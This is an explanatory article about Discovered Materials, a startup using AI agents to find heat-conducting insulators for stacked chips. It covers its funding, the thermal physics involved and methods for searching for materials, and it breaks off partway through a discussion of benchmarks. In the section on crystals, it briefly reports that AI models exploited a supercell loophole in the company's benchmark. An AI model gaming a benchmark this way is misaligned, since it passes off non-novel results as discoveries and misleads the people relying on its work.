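# Discovered Materials: AI agents, heat-conducting insulators for chips and a $9 million seed round

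## The company, its founders and the August 2026 round

Discovered Materials is a San Francisco startup that uses AI agents (language models that work in a loop with software tools) to look for new materials for computer chips. Its main target is an unusual kind of electrical insulator that also carries heat away. Chipmakers want to stack memory on top of processors, but heat trapped in the stack is one of the main obstacles. On 10 August 2026 the company announced it had raised $9 million in a seed round, an early sale of shares that usually pays for a young company's first staff and equipment.

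Lightspeed India Partners, a venture capital firm, led the round, according to the press release from Discovered Materials (2026). Y Combinator, the Californian programme that trains and funds new startups, also invested, as did the venture firm Peak XV Partners and three individuals: Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, Gokul Rajaram and Thariq Shihipar. The release does not include the company's valuation or the amount each investor contributed. Entrepreneur India's *Discovered Materials Raises USD9 Mn Seed Round* (2026) puts the funding of Indian deep-tech startups at $1.62 billion over 140 rounds by July 2026, or about $11.6 million a round. That average includes later and larger rounds, so by this rough comparison $9 million is a respectable sum for a seed round but not an extraordinary one.

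The company plans to spend the $9 million on more staff, a bigger laboratory and more capacity for its agents. It estimates that taking a new material from a science experiment to a chip factory takes years and hundreds of millions of dollars. The round is less than a twentieth of even the low end of that estimate. It should pay for a good deal of computing and a fair number of laboratory samples, but someone else, presumably a chipmaker or a large chemical supplier, would have to pay for most of the work of getting a material into a factory.

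Hemant Mohapatra, the Lightspeed partner quoted in the release, called heat "a very urgent wedge", investors' slang for the first narrow market through which a startup hopes to reach a wider one. He also said that the founders could compress years of materials research into days. The company itself refers in the release to compressing months of research into days, and on its Y Combinator profile it aims to turn more than ten years of laboratory work into months. These claims cover different stretches of work, and the release gives no timings for any of them. The months-to-days claim is the easiest to believe, because much of the early work is reading, calculating and planning, which software can plainly speed up. It is less clear that software can do the same for growing a film and testing it for years of use.

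### From Matforge to Discovered Materials

The founders, Akash Ramdas and Advaith Sridhar, met more than a decade ago as students at IIT Madras, the engineering university in Chennai. They started the company in 2026 and took it through Y Combinator's spring 2026 batch under the name Matforge. Y Combinator's Matforge profile lists a team of two. The company had taken its present name by the time of the August announcement. In a September directory of semiconductor startups, Y Combinator (2026) gave Discovered Materials almost the same description as Matforge and still listed two employees. Directory entries go out of date, but the company was clearly very small when it raised the money. In November 2026 it also sought outside help, offering up to $1 million in prizes for solving five old problems in materials science, according to Hindustan Times' *IIT Madras alumni-founded AI startup offers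 up to $1 million* (2026).

Ramdas provides the materials science expertise. He earned a master's degree and a doctorate at Stanford and stayed there as a postdoctoral researcher. The company says he has worked on chip materials for 11 years. His best-known research is on very thin electrical conductors for the wiring inside chips, which the company says Intel and TSMC have adopted into their roadmaps. Roadmaps are plans for future products, so even by the company's account the conductors are still some way from production. That research was on metals that carry current, whereas the startup is mostly looking for insulators. Much of the laboratory technique is the same, because both involve growing an extremely thin layer and testing whether it behaves as calculated.

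Sridhar, the chief executive, has a master's degree in AI from Carnegie Mellon University. He was the founding applied scientist at Persona AI, where he built agents that work through long tasks for telecom and cryptocurrency companies. Luma Labs acquired Persona AI, and Sridhar worked there as a research engineer. (Luma Labs is very probably the AI company Luma (2026), which sells agents for making text, images, video and audio. His old employer appears to be unrelated to Persona AI (2026), a Houston maker of humanoid robots.) Matforge, the startup's earlier website, described his work as post-training, evaluations and agentic harnesses. Post-training is the further training that turns a language model into a usable assistant, and evaluations are tests of what a model can do. This experience is close to what the new company needs from him, because its search is built around frontier models,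 the most capable general-purpose models. It can rent most of these from the companies that make them.

### What the company is looking for, and what it says it has made

Discovered Materials is looking for electrical insulators that conduct heat well. Its web page *Material Discovery Bench*, about a test of how well AI models find such materials, describes them as "new thermally conductive dielectric materials" for 3D chips. The materials also have to survive the temperatures of chip manufacturing, but heat resistance alone is not enough. Silicon dioxide, the glass that chipmakers have used as an insulator for decades, stays solid to well over 1,000 °C but conducts heat poorly, so a layer of it can sit unharmed in a hot chip while keeping the heat in.

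Ramdas said in the press release that in three months "we have made new thermal materials" matching products that the largest chemical companies took years to develop. EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* (2026) describes these as thermal interface materials, which are pastes, pads or layers that fill the gap between a chip package and its cooler. They sit outside the package, in a thicker layer than the insulation between a chip's wires, and must meet different requirements. The company made and tested them during its time at Y Combinator, and has not said that any of them are candidates from its benchmark.

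The claim suggests that the founders can get from an idea to a tested sample quickly, but its significance is hard to judge because the release names no competing product and gives no measurements. Entrepreneur India went slightly further than Ramdas, who had said "we", by crediting the company's AI systems with developing the materials. The agents may well have contributed, but Ramdas's statement doesn't make clear how much of the work they did and how much a materials scientist with 11 years of practice did.

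### Crystals, films, insulators and agents

A crystal is a solid whose atoms form a pattern that repeats in three dimensions. The repeating box is called the unit cell. A scientist can describe a whole crystal by giving the lengths and angles of the box's edges and which atoms sit where inside it. Silicon's usual cell is a cube about 0.54 nanometres (billionths of a metre) on a side, with eight atoms in it. Crystals are convenient for computers because a calculation on a handful of atoms can stand in for a piece of material containing trillions. The same elements can form different structures, as with diamond and graphite, which are both pure carbon but have different cells and very different properties. Different boxes can also describe the same crystal. Doubling the cell in every direction gives a "supercell" with eight times as many atoms, which describes exactly the same material. AI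 models found this loophole in the company's benchmark.

The materials in a chip are mostly thin films, from under a nanometre to a few micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) thick, grown on a surface such as a silicon wafer. A film ten nanometres thick is only about twenty silicon-sized unit cells deep. At that scale, the vibrations that carry heat scatter off the film's surfaces and the boundaries between the small crystal grains that often make it up, so a film usually conducts heat worse than a large, perfect crystal of the same substance. The surface underneath also affects which structure forms. For these reasons, a material that chemists have long been able to make as a powder may still pose new problems as a film.

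A dielectric is an electrical insulator; in a chip it fills the space between wires and between layers. No current flows through it to speak of, but an electric field does pull its positive and negative charges slightly apart. The dielectric constant measures how strongly a material responds in this way. For two flat conductors of area A, a distance d apart, the capacitance (the charge they store per volt) is

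C = ε₀ × ε_vac × A / d

where ε₀ is the dielectric constant of the material between them and ε_vac is a fixed constant of nature, the permittivity of empty space. (Many textbooks write ε₀ for the latter. The company uses it for the material's response to a steady field.) Empty space has a dielectric constant of 1 and silicon dioxide about 3.9. Neighbouring wires in a chip act like the two conductors in the formula, and the circuit has to charge and discharge them whenever a signal changes. A high constant therefore slows signals and wastes energy, which is why the company's benchmark accepts only materials below 10.

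Thermal conductivity, written κ, measures how readily a material carries heat, in watts per metre per kelvin, or W/(m·K). When heat flows steadily through a flat layer of thickness d, the difference in temperature between its two faces is

ΔT = q × d / κ

where q is the heat flux, the power passing through each unit of area. The company puts q at roughly 140 watts per square centimetre for today's GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. If all of that had to cross ten micrometres of silicon dioxide, with a κ of about 1.4, one face would be 10 degrees hotter than the other. With a κ of 20, the minimum in the company's benchmark, the difference would be 0.7 degrees. Real chips are messier than a flat slab, but the proportion holds: fourteen times the conductivity gives a fourteenth of the temperature drop.

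An electrical insulator can also conduct heat well. In metals, the electrons that carry current also carry most of the heat, so electrical and thermal conduction seem to go together. In an insulator, atomic vibrations carry the heat, and they can travel very well through a stiff, regular crystal of light atoms. Diamond is an insulator and conducts heat several times better than copper. Such materials are rare, and a chipmaker needs one that will also grow as a good film in the right place.

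An AI agent is a language model that chooses tools, reads their results and decides what to do next. The software around it, called the harness, contains its instructions, tools, memory and rules for submitting an answer. To check whether a proposed crystal would hold together, the model requests a calculation, and the harness runs the program and returns the result as text. The model then alters the crystal, requests another calculation or submits what it has. Each run in the company's benchmark uses between 30 and 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Entrepreneur India reported that the company's agents go through thousands of hypothetical materials a day, using custom harnesses built around frontier models. Since competitors can rent many of the same models, any lasting advantage would probably have to come from the harness, the checks on what the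 agents submit, and the laboratory.

### From idea to product

A new chip material has to pass through six steps. First, an agent or a scientist proposes a candidate crystal structure, written down as a unit cell and the atoms in it. Second, simulation programs estimate whether the crystal is stable, how well it conducts heat and how strongly it responds to an electric field. Third, someone writes a synthesis recipe, which gives the method, ingredients, temperatures and other conditions for growing the material as a film. Fourth, experimenters follow the recipe and check that the atoms have settled into the intended structure. The company was trying this step with one benchmark candidate and, as EconoTimes reported on 20 October 2026, had announced no success. Fifth, a chipmaker qualifies the film by testing whether it survives the rest of the production process, leaves the neighbouring parts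 unharmed and keeps working for years. Sixth, the material goes into manufacture, which requires suppliers to deliver the ingredients in volume, around the world and at a tolerable cost. Intel Capital, Intel's investment arm, says in *Investing in the Future of Materials* that it invests in materials companies partly to build this capacity.

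## Why stacked chips need an insulator that conducts heat

### The energy cost of moving a bit

When a language model writes a reply, the processor repeatedly fetches the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, from memory. It does only a little arithmetic on each weight before moving to the next. Each bit travels as a change of voltage on a wire, and charging a wire twice as long takes about twice the energy. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a processor built to run reasoning models, puts the energy at 0.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit for every millimetre travelled inside a memory chip.

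AI processors already have memory close by, in the same package. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies, each a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, that sits beside the processor. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) list a stack of HBM4, the newest kind, as using 40 watts to deliver 1,638 gigabytes a second, which works out to about 3 picojoules per bit. By their figures, an ordinary DDR5 memory module, which plugs into a circuit board, uses about 29 picojoules per bit.

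3D stacking goes further by putting the memory on top of the logic. Hybrid bonding, one of the densest ways to do this, fuses copper pads on one die directly to copper pads on the other. In *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) give figures of 110,000 connections per square millimetre and 0.66 to 0.88 picojoules per bit, which is 77% to 83% less energy than HBM uses. *M3D-FLOW* (2026), another design for memory stacked on a processor, cites values as low as 0.3 picojoules per bit.

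Discovered Materials says that stacking would improve energy per bit by 10 to 100 times. The company is comparing stacked memory with memory spread out on a circuit board, and its claim is fair for that comparison, since these figures give a gain of roughly 33 to 98 times over a DDR5 module. But Nvidia has used HBM in its leading data-centre GPUs for years. The gain over HBM is four to six times on the figures from Li and colleagues. It is about 11 times if we compare the 3.44 picojoules that *RPU* gives for the previous HBM generation with the lowest value in *M3D-FLOW*. For buyers of AI chips, the gain should therefore be near the bottom of the company's range, or below it.

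The company also says that most of the energy lost in AI processors goes into moving data between memory and logic, which looks like an overstatement. *ETCInfer* (2026), a paper on scheduling software for AI data centres, attributes 80% to 85% of a GPU card's power to the processor die in compute-heavy work and about 16% to memory. Ma and Patterson's figures agree fairly well, since eight HBM4 stacks at 40 watts each would draw 320 watts in a GPU that uses about 2,000. Some of the die's power goes into moving data too, but mostly over distances that stacked memory would not shorten. If stacking cut memory power to a fifth, the card would use about 13% less power.

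Speed may be the better reason to stack. Memory bandwidth limits how fast a model can produce tokens, and hybrid bonding offers far more connections than HBM. In simulations checked against a real stacked chip, Li and colleagues found designs that ran up to 3.64 times as fast as GPUs. That gain is large but well short of the "10x chip performance" in the company's headline.

### How hot a GPU runs

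Discovered Materials' press release says today's GPUs have a heat flux of roughly 140 watts per square centimetre. This can be roughly checked against Rubin, Nvidia's main data-centre GPU of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* puts its power at 2.3 kilowatts, up from 1.8. Glenn K. Lockwood's technical notes list two processor dies, each as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. That limit is about 8.6 square centimetres, so the two dies cover about 17. If they produced all 2.3 kilowatts, the average flux would be 134 watts per square centimetre. If they produced 80% to 85% of the power, it would be nearer 110, or about 85 for the 1.8-kilowatt version. Discovered Materials' figure is therefore high for an average over today's GPUs but reasonable for the hottest of them.

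The release also calls this flux "hotter than a space shuttle nose cone" during re-entry. The comparison is true of heat flux, not temperature. The nose cone reached roughly 1,600 °C, at which a surface radiates about 70 watts per square centimetre. A GPU passes more heat through each square centimetre but stays below 100 °C because coolant removes the heat.

*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026), a study of computing in space that takes Rubin as its starting point, gives a temperature of 45 °C for the chip's liquid coolant on Earth and an estimated 85 to 90 °C for its transistors. That leaves a difference of only 40 to 45 degrees to drive heat through everything between the transistors and the coolant.

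### When the insulator starts to matter

A one-micrometre layer of silicon dioxide accounts for about 1 degree of that difference. By the conduction law, ΔT = q × d / κ, a flux of 140 watts per square centimetre (1.4 million watts per square metre) produces a temperature drop across the layer of 1,400,000 × 0.000001 / 1.4 = 1 degree. With a κ of 20, the drop would be 0.07 degrees. A chipmaker would be unlikely to adopt a new material for a reduction of 0.93 of a degree, and in an ordinary GPU the reduction would usually be smaller still. Its transistors face the circuit board and its cooler sits on the back of the silicon, so most of the heat leaves through the silicon, which conducts heat well, without crossing the wiring.

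In a stack, only one die touches the cooler, so heat from the others has to pass through their neighbours, including the wiring. A modern chip has more than a dozen layers of wires, several micrometres thick in all, and the insulator between the finest wires often conducts heat much worse than silicon dioxide. Manufacturers make it porous to lower its dielectric constant, and the pores block heat. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Thermal Trap* gives these porous films a κ of 0.1 to 0.5. At the company's flux, one micrometre of film with a κ of 0.2 adds 7 degrees. The glues and polymers that join some dies conduct about as badly and can be thicker. Ten micrometres of such a polymer, with no metal running through it, would add 70 degrees, which is more than the whole allowance.

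The number of tiers (layers of working circuits) matters even more. Suppose that each of N tiers gives off the same flux q and has one insulating layer on the side towards the cooler. The layer nearest the cooler carries the heat of all N tiers, the next layer carries the heat of N − 1, and so on down to the last, which carries the heat of one. Added together, the temperature differences come to

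ΔT = (q × d / κ) × N(N + 1) / 2.

For three tiers the last factor is 6, and for twelve it is 78. If each tier produces 53 watts per square centimetre and has one micrometre of porous insulator with a κ of 0.2, the insulator adds 16 degrees to a three-tier stack and about 207 to a twelve-tier one. With a κ of 20, it adds 2 degrees to the twelve-tier stack. Real stacks run cooler than calculated here because their wiring contains copper. The resistance grows in proportion to the number of layers, and the temperature rises roughly as the square of that number, because each added tier also brings its own heat. Semiconductor Engineering writes that resistance grows exponentially with the height of a stack, which overstates the growth.

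*Thermal Scaffolding for Ultra-Dense 3D Integrated Circuits*, a 2023 simulation study by Rich, Hagiwara and colleagues at Stanford and Fujitsu, makes the most detailed case for a heat-conducting insulator. They modelled tiers of AI processors at 53 watts per square centimetre each, with a temperature limit of 125 °C. Conventional design allowed three tiers. They then added narrow metal pillars to carry heat vertically, and replaced the insulator in the top 240 nanometres of each tier's wiring with diamond to carry heat sideways to the nearest pillar. This allowed twelve tiers, with 10% more area and 3% more signal delay.

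Without the diamond, metal pillars alone could also cool twelve tiers, but they took up 34% more area and added 7% to the delay. So in this design the metal carries most of the heat vertically, and the better insulator lets the designer use much less of it. The insulator also helps where pillars cannot go. In a six-tier version, it cut the local temperature rise beneath a memory block 25 micrometres square from 15 degrees to 5.

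Such hot spots are common because a busy arithmetic unit can give off several times the chip's average flux. At 600 watts per square centimetre, the temperature drops by a little over 4 degrees across a micrometre of silicon dioxide and by 30 degrees across a micrometre of the porous kind. A film that spreads the heat sideways lowers the peak flux before the heat crosses other layers.

### How an insulator carries heat

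Atoms in a crystal pull on their neighbours, so when one moves it tugs at the next, and the vibrations that carry an insulator's heat run through it as waves. Physicists treat small packets of these waves as particles, which they call phonons. To a first approximation

κ ≈ ⅓ × C × v × ℓ

where C is the heat needed to warm a unit volume by one degree, v is the speed of the phonons and ℓ is their mean free path, the average distance they travel before something scatters them. (A full calculation adds up the contributions of many kinds of vibration separately.)

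Diamond conducts heat about 1,400 times as well as glassy silicon dioxide, mostly because its phonons have a longer mean free path. They travel roughly 270 nanometres between collisions, compared with about 0.6 nanometres in silicon dioxide, where the disordered atoms scatter them almost at once. This accounts for a factor of more than 400. Phonons also move about three times as fast in diamond, while the two materials store similar amounts of heat per unit volume.

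Waves travel faster through a crystal with light atoms and stiff bonds, much as a pluck travels faster along a light, tight string than a heavy, slack one. Light atoms and stiff bonds also raise the frequencies of the vibrations, so fewer phonons are present at room temperature to collide with one another. A simple repeating pattern also improves conduction. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest search of its kind in *Probing the Limit of Heat Transfer in Inorganic Crystals with Deep Learning*, using a machine-learned model to compute the conductivity of 236,574 crystals. The shear modulus, a measure of stiffness, had the strongest correlation with conductivity of the properties they compared. Most of the crystals fell between 1 and 10 W/(m·K), and fewer than 1% exceeded 100. When the researchers checked the leading candidates with more exact calculations, none conducted heat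 better than diamond.

They also found that three-element compounds tend not to conduct heat better than the best two-element compound of the same elements. A startup looking for new crystals is therefore unlikely to find a better conductor than diamond, but it might still find one that conducts well enough and is easier to grow.

A phonon that could travel 270 nanometres through a large diamond soon meets a surface in a film 100 nanometres thick, and it also has to cross the boundaries between grains. Rich and colleagues fitted measurements on diamond films using a resistance of 1.15 × 10⁻⁹ m²·K/W at each grain boundary, the same as that of 2.3 micrometres of perfect diamond. If the grains are 160 nanometres across, the boundaries alone limit the conductivity to 160/1.15, or about 140 W/(m·K), however well the diamond inside the grains conducts heat. The full model gives a conductivity of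 106 W/(m·K).

Heat also meets resistance where the film touches other materials. Phonons don't cross easily between solids whose atoms vibrate at different frequencies, and Semiconductor Engineering ranks this among the largest sources of thermal resistance in advanced chips. If the contact on each side of a 100-nanometre film adds 10⁻⁸ m²·K/W, a fairly ordinary value, a film with a κ of 20 has an effective κ of only 4 for heat crossing it. Perfect diamond, with a κ of 2,000, would raise that only to 5. Beyond a certain point, a better crystal does little for heat flowing straight through a thin layer, and clean, well-matched contacts do more. Diamond is most useful for spreading heat sideways, because the heat runs along the film without having to cross a contact at every step.

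### Insulators that already conduct heat

Materials scientists have known good heat-conducting insulators for a long time. The table compares four well-known heat conductors with silicon dioxide.

| Material | κ in bulk, W/(m·K) | κ as a film, W/(m·K) | Dielectric constant | Deposition temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon dioxide | 1.4 | about 1 to 1.4 | 3.9 | about 200–400 °C |
| Aluminium nitride | about 300 | about 35–100 at 600 nm thick | about 9 | below 100 °C for such films; above 1,000 °C for the best crystals |
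| Boron nitride, hexagonal | about 400 along its layers, 5 across them | varies widely with the order and direction of the layers | about 4–7, depending on direction | usually around 1,000 °C or more for well-ordered films |
| Boron arsenide | about 1,000 | no settled value | about 10 | large crystals grow at roughly 900 °C |
| Diamond | about 2,000 | modelled: 106–500 along the film, 30–106 through it | 5.7 in bulk; estimated at 4 as a film | usually 600–1,000 °C; 400 °C by a newer method |

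The bulk values for diamond and boron arsenide come from Li, Chen and colleagues, and the film values and growth temperatures for diamond come from Rich and colleagues. The other values are rounded figures from the general literature, and samples differ a good deal.

The temperatures in the last column largely determine whether a material can be used. A manufacturer makes the transistors first, at high temperature, and then builds the wiring over them. Once the copper and its insulation are in place, the chip can withstand only about 400 °C. Higher temperatures can drive copper into the surrounding material, damage the porous insulator and alter the transistors below. A film for the wiring, or for a tier built on top of finished tiers, therefore has to form below that limit, preferably well below, because the chip may be heated many times. At these temperatures, atoms landing on the surface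 have little energy to move into their proper places, so the film tends to be disordered or full of small grains, which shortens the path of phonons.

Boron arsenide conducts heat very well as a crystal but is hard to use as an insulating film. Theorists predicted a thermal conductivity of 2,240 W/(m·K), and experimenters later measured about 1,000 in carefully grown crystals, still more than twice that of copper. But it is a semiconductor with a fairly small band gap, so it is a weaker insulator than the others, and there is no established way to deposit it over finished wiring. Hexagonal boron nitride is a much better insulator, but it consists of flat sheets. Heat travels easily along the sheets and hardly at all between them, so a film has to be well ordered, with its sheets aligned in the direction the heat needs to flow.

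Diamond has come closest to the full set of requirements. Rich and colleagues drew on earlier experiments by co-author Mohamadali Malakoutian and others, who grew diamond at 400 °C with grains about 650 nanometres across. But the layer Rich and colleagues simulated was thinner than any of the films behind their model, and they estimated its dielectric constant from other films. In November 2025, IEEE, the engineers' professional body, featured work on a diamond "blanket" a few micrometres thick that spreads heat from within the chip (IEEE, 2025). Diamond grains usually widen as the film grows, so a thick blanket should conduct heat better than a layer that must fit among wires 100 or 200 nanometres deep, and could work even if the thinner layer does not.

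Aluminium nitride is perhaps the harder rival for a company selling new materials. Sputtering, a standard factory method that knocks atoms off a solid target onto the wafer, can deposit it below 100 °C, which finished wiring could survive. Good films keep a tenth to a third of the bulk thermal conductivity, and they meet the company's benchmark on its two main properties. Even the low end of that range, a κ of about 35, is above the minimum of 20, and the dielectric constant of about 9 is just under the limit of 10.

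Today's porous insulators have a dielectric constant of about 2, so filling the same space with aluminium nitride would raise the capacitance between neighbouring wires more than fourfold. Even diamond, at 4, would double it. This is why Rich and colleagues kept the porous insulator around the fine signal wires and used diamond only in the top layers. A material with a dielectric constant near 4 and a κ of 20 or more in a film 100 nanometres thick would be very useful if it also grew readily at 300 °C. No material in the table clearly meets all of these requirements, so there is still room for a new one. Its advantage would have to come largely from how it grows, which is hard to predict from the κ and dielectric constant of a perfect crystal.

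Boron nitride has also drawn interest for the interposer, a flat base in the package that carries and connects the GPU and its memory. *Thermal Analysis of 3D GPU-Memory Architectures with Boron Nitride Interposer* (2025) reports a simulation in which replacing silicon with hexagonal boron nitride lowered hot spots by 20 degrees at 300 watts per square centimetre. It equates this with a fall of about 6% in thermal resistance. Together, these figures imply a total temperature rise of more than 300 degrees, far beyond what a working chip could stand. In a chip with room for a 45-degree rise, a 6% improvement would lower the temperature by about 3 degrees. An interposer can also be made separately and attached later, so the 400 °C limit on finished wiring need not apply to it.

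### Other ways to cool a stack

Better liquid cooling is the most obvious alternative, and the industry is already paying for it. Researchers at KAIST, the South Korean technical university, forecast that GPU packages will reach 4,400 watts in 2028 and move from liquid-cooled plates to immersion in liquid, Tom's Hardware reports. Frore Systems, which makes cooling hardware, has shaped the channels in its plates to match a chip's hot spots. According to Tom's Hardware, the company says the plates can handle 600 watts per square centimetre with coolant arriving at 40 °C, twice as much as standard plates.

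Colder or faster coolant helps every tier, but it does not shrink the temperature difference between the cooler and the deepest tier. In the three-tier stack that Rich and colleagues simulated with a very good heat sink, the resistance of the tiers accounted for 85% of the problem. However, their heat sink used boiling water at 100 °C, only 25 degrees below the limit. When they switched to room-temperature water in channels cut into the silicon, the conventional design allowed five tiers instead of three, and adding the diamond and pillars raised that to eight. Better cooling and a better insulator therefore complement each other, but the insulator's advantage shrank from a factor of four to 1.6. For a product with only two or three tiers, a chipmaker might well buy the better cooler and keep the existing insulator.

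Backside power delivery puts the wires that supply electricity behind the transistors. This reduces electrical losses and frees space for signal wires, but it can make cooling harder. Manufacturers have to thin the silicon to reach the transistors from behind, and thin silicon spreads less heat sideways. imec, a Belgian chip research centre, estimates that this could raise temperatures by about 14 degrees. Backside power delivery may therefore be a good first use for a heat-conducting insulator. Power wires carry a steady voltage, so a higher dielectric constant does them little harm, and a film of the insulator could spread some of the heat that the thicker silicon used to spread.

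Designers can also reduce the heat a stack produces. Ma and Patterson suggest running its logic at a low clock speed and voltage, since producing tokens needs little arithmetic for each byte fetched. This approach is better suited to chips that only run models than to chips that also train them. Li, Xue and colleagues checked their simulator against a chip made with memory-stacking technology already in commercial use. Poor heat conduction limits how much power a stack can handle and how many hot tiers it can hold, but Discovered Materials goes too far in saying that it makes 3D chips "unviable".

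The hardest near-term case is HBM placed directly on a full-power GPU. The GPU's heat then has to escape through the memory, which loses its stored charge faster as it warms. In a thermal study of this arrangement by imec (2025), the simulated GPU peaked at 141.7 °C. The engineers lowered the peak to 70.8 °C by removing the base die from the memory stack, merging memory dies, slowing the GPU's clock and cooling the package from both sides. These changes did not require a new insulator, but they did sacrifice some of the GPU's speed.

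## How AI agents search for a new material

### From a research direction to a crystal

At Discovered Materials, Ramdas chooses the research directions and agents then explore them around the clock, his co-founder Sridhar told TechCrunch's Fernholz in *Discovered Materials is playing AI whack-a-mole to hunt cooler chips*. A direction might be nitrides of light elements. Choosing a direction greatly narrows the search, because about 80 usable elements give more than 80,000 possible sets of three, and each set can combine in many proportions and structures.

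*The AI Material Hunt That Begins Inside the Fab* (2026), a blog post from the web-hosting company HostZealot, has the fullest public description of the next steps. It gives no source, but the description matches how most such agents work. The agents search chemical databases and research papers, then propose a combination of elements and a crystal structure. An agent rarely has to start from nothing, because it can take a known crystal and swap one element for another from the same column of the periodic table, or use the structure of one compound with the elements of another.

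The agent then calls the simulation tools, ideally starting with those that need the least computation. One program lets the atoms settle into the nearest low-energy arrangement, which often differs from the proposed one. Others estimate the crystal's stability, stiffness, dielectric constant and thermal conductivity. A candidate in the company's benchmark must meet the requirements for all of these properties.

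The agent uses the results to choose its next proposal. If a crystal containing titanium conducts heat well but has a dielectric constant of 14, above the benchmark's limit of 10, the agent might replace the titanium with silicon, which usually responds less strongly to an electric field. If the new crystal is unstable, the agent has to change the structure too and rerun the calculations. Mohapatra, the Lightspeed partner, compared this to playing "whack-a-mole with atomic structures". The loop ends when the agent submits a candidate, gives up on that line of search or reaches its computing limit.

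### What the company has disclosed

Fernholz reports that Discovered Materials uses Anthropic's models in its own harness to propose materials, and runs the simulations with physics models its founders trained. The physics models are probably machine-learned potentials, fast substitutes for quantum calculations. The harness must work with other companies' models, since the benchmark released at the same time also tested models from OpenAI and Moonshot, and an OpenAI model came first.

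According to Sridhar, Ramdas made perhaps 20 guesses a day during his doctorate, and the agents now make thousands. But a guess that an expert has considered for half an hour is presumably better than a typical guess by an agent, and the company hasn't published a success rate for either.

More guesses also mean that more bad candidates pass the checks. Suppose the agents make 2,000 guesses a day, two of which are good, and the simulations pass both but also wrongly pass 1% of the rest. Then 22 candidates pass, and 20 of them are bad. At the same odds, a person making 20 guesses a day would need 50 days to find one good material, so the agents are still much faster. But if each of the 22 candidates needs a laboratory experiment to find the two good ones, the laboratory spends most of its time on failures. Mohapatra seems to have something like this in mind when he says that the bottleneck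 is filtering and making candidates, rather than finding more of them. He also expects the prediction of new substances to become a commodity as models improve.

The founders say a run takes about eight hours. Since a run uses 30 to 100 million tokens, that is 1,000 to 3,500 tokens a second, much faster than a large model normally writes. Most of the tokens are therefore probably instructions, earlier results and notes that the model rereads at each step. One run that Discovered Materials quotes from had 638 messages. If it was of typical size, it used 47,000 to 157,000 tokens per message, about what one would expect if the model was rereading a long history. Much of the skill in building a harness is in deciding what to keep in that history, because if a failed attempt is left out, the model may well repeat it.

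The company has not explained how its agents divide the work. Its Y Combinator profile mentions "a swarm of AI agents", which could mean many copies of one agent, each exploring a different direction, or a team in which one agent proposes, another simulates and a third criticises. Running many copies would mainly make the search faster, while a team might also catch errors, provided that the critic doesn't miss the same errors as the proposer.

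Other groups have published this kind of detail. *System of Agentic AI for the Discovery of Metal-Organic Frameworks* (Jaffrelot Inizan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that designs porous crystals built from metal atoms and organic molecules. It chains language models, diffusion models (which generate the structures) and quantum-mechanical checks, and the team also made some of the materials. Outsiders also don't know how accurate Discovered Materials' physics models are, how many guesses pass each check, or how often Ramdas redirects a search.

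### Screening, generation and Bayesian optimisation

The oldest of the main alternatives is to screen a fixed database. Researchers check a list of crystals against a set of requirements to produce a shortlist. Li, Chen and colleagues searched for heat conductors this way. Screening is simple, repeatable and easy to run on many computers at once, but it cannot find a crystal that is missing from the list. It also depends on the accuracy of the model that ranks the candidates. Riebesell (2025) compared such models on a fixed pool of crystals and found that even a model with small average errors can pass many unstable ones, because so many candidates lie close to the line between stable and unstable. Machine-learned potentials had nonetheless become good enough for a first screening that uses little compute.

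After training on a large collection of known crystal structures, a generative model can directly produce new ones, each a unit cell with atoms in it. Users can sometimes specify the elements or the symmetry. Many of these models work by diffusion, starting from randomly placed atoms and moving them in small steps towards a plausible crystal. They can produce thousands of structures quickly, including arrangements that no known compound has. On its own, a generative model doesn't learn from candidates that fail. Generative models also don't always outperform older methods. In *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals*, Szymanski and Bartel (2025) compared four generative techniques with two simple baselines and found that one of the baselines, ion exchange, which swaps elements in known compounds, was better at generating novel materials.

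Bayesian optimisation does learn from each result. The candidates tested so far go in, along with their measured values, and the method returns the next candidate to test. It fits a statistical model that gives every untested candidate x a predicted value μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), and then picks the candidate with the highest score on a rule such as

score(x) = μ(x) + β × σ(x)

where β sets how much the search favours the unknown. Suppose one crystal has a predicted thermal conductivity of 25, give or take 2, and another has 18, give or take 10. With β = 1 they score 27 and 28, so the method tests the second, which might turn out to be much better than expected. This works very well for tuning a few continuous quantities, such as the temperature and pressure of a furnace. Crystals are harder, because there is no smooth path from one set of elements to another, and because a materials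 company wants many different good candidates instead of a single best one.

An agent starts with a goal in words, a set of tools and whatever it can read, and it returns a candidate material with its reasons. It can also use the other three methods as tools, by querying a database, generating a batch of structures with a generative model or using an optimiser to choose the next test. The useful comparison is therefore between a fixed pipeline of these tools and the same tools directed by a language model.

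In an early comparison of methods for finding insulating dielectrics, Wizwand's leaderboard *Materials Discovery on Materials Discovery Benchmark Insulating Dielectrics* gives a hit rate of 21.54% for LLEMA, a search guided by a language model, and 0.91% for MatterGen, a well-known generative model. A language model is not enough on its own, since LLMatDesign, which is also built around one, scored only 0.21%. The comparison is also uneven, because LLEMA improves its proposals using the results of earlier ones, and the leaderboard doesn't include a generative model combined with a good filter, which is how a laboratory would normally use one.

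### Agents against fixed pipelines

Malik, Doherty and colleagues (2026), in *MADE*, made a fairer comparison by testing whole search strategies under the same budget. Each strategy proposes one crystal at a time and receives a formation energy, the energy gained or lost when the elements combine. It has 50 such queries. A find counts if it is new and its energy is close to or below that of the most stable mixture of known compounds with the same composition. The researchers ran five searches in each of 30 chemical systems, made of three, four or five metallic elements, and measured speed by the acceleration factor

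AF(k) = (queries that random search needs for k finds) / (queries that the strategy needs for k finds).

If random search needs 48 queries to find six materials and another strategy needs eight, the second has an acceleration factor of 6.

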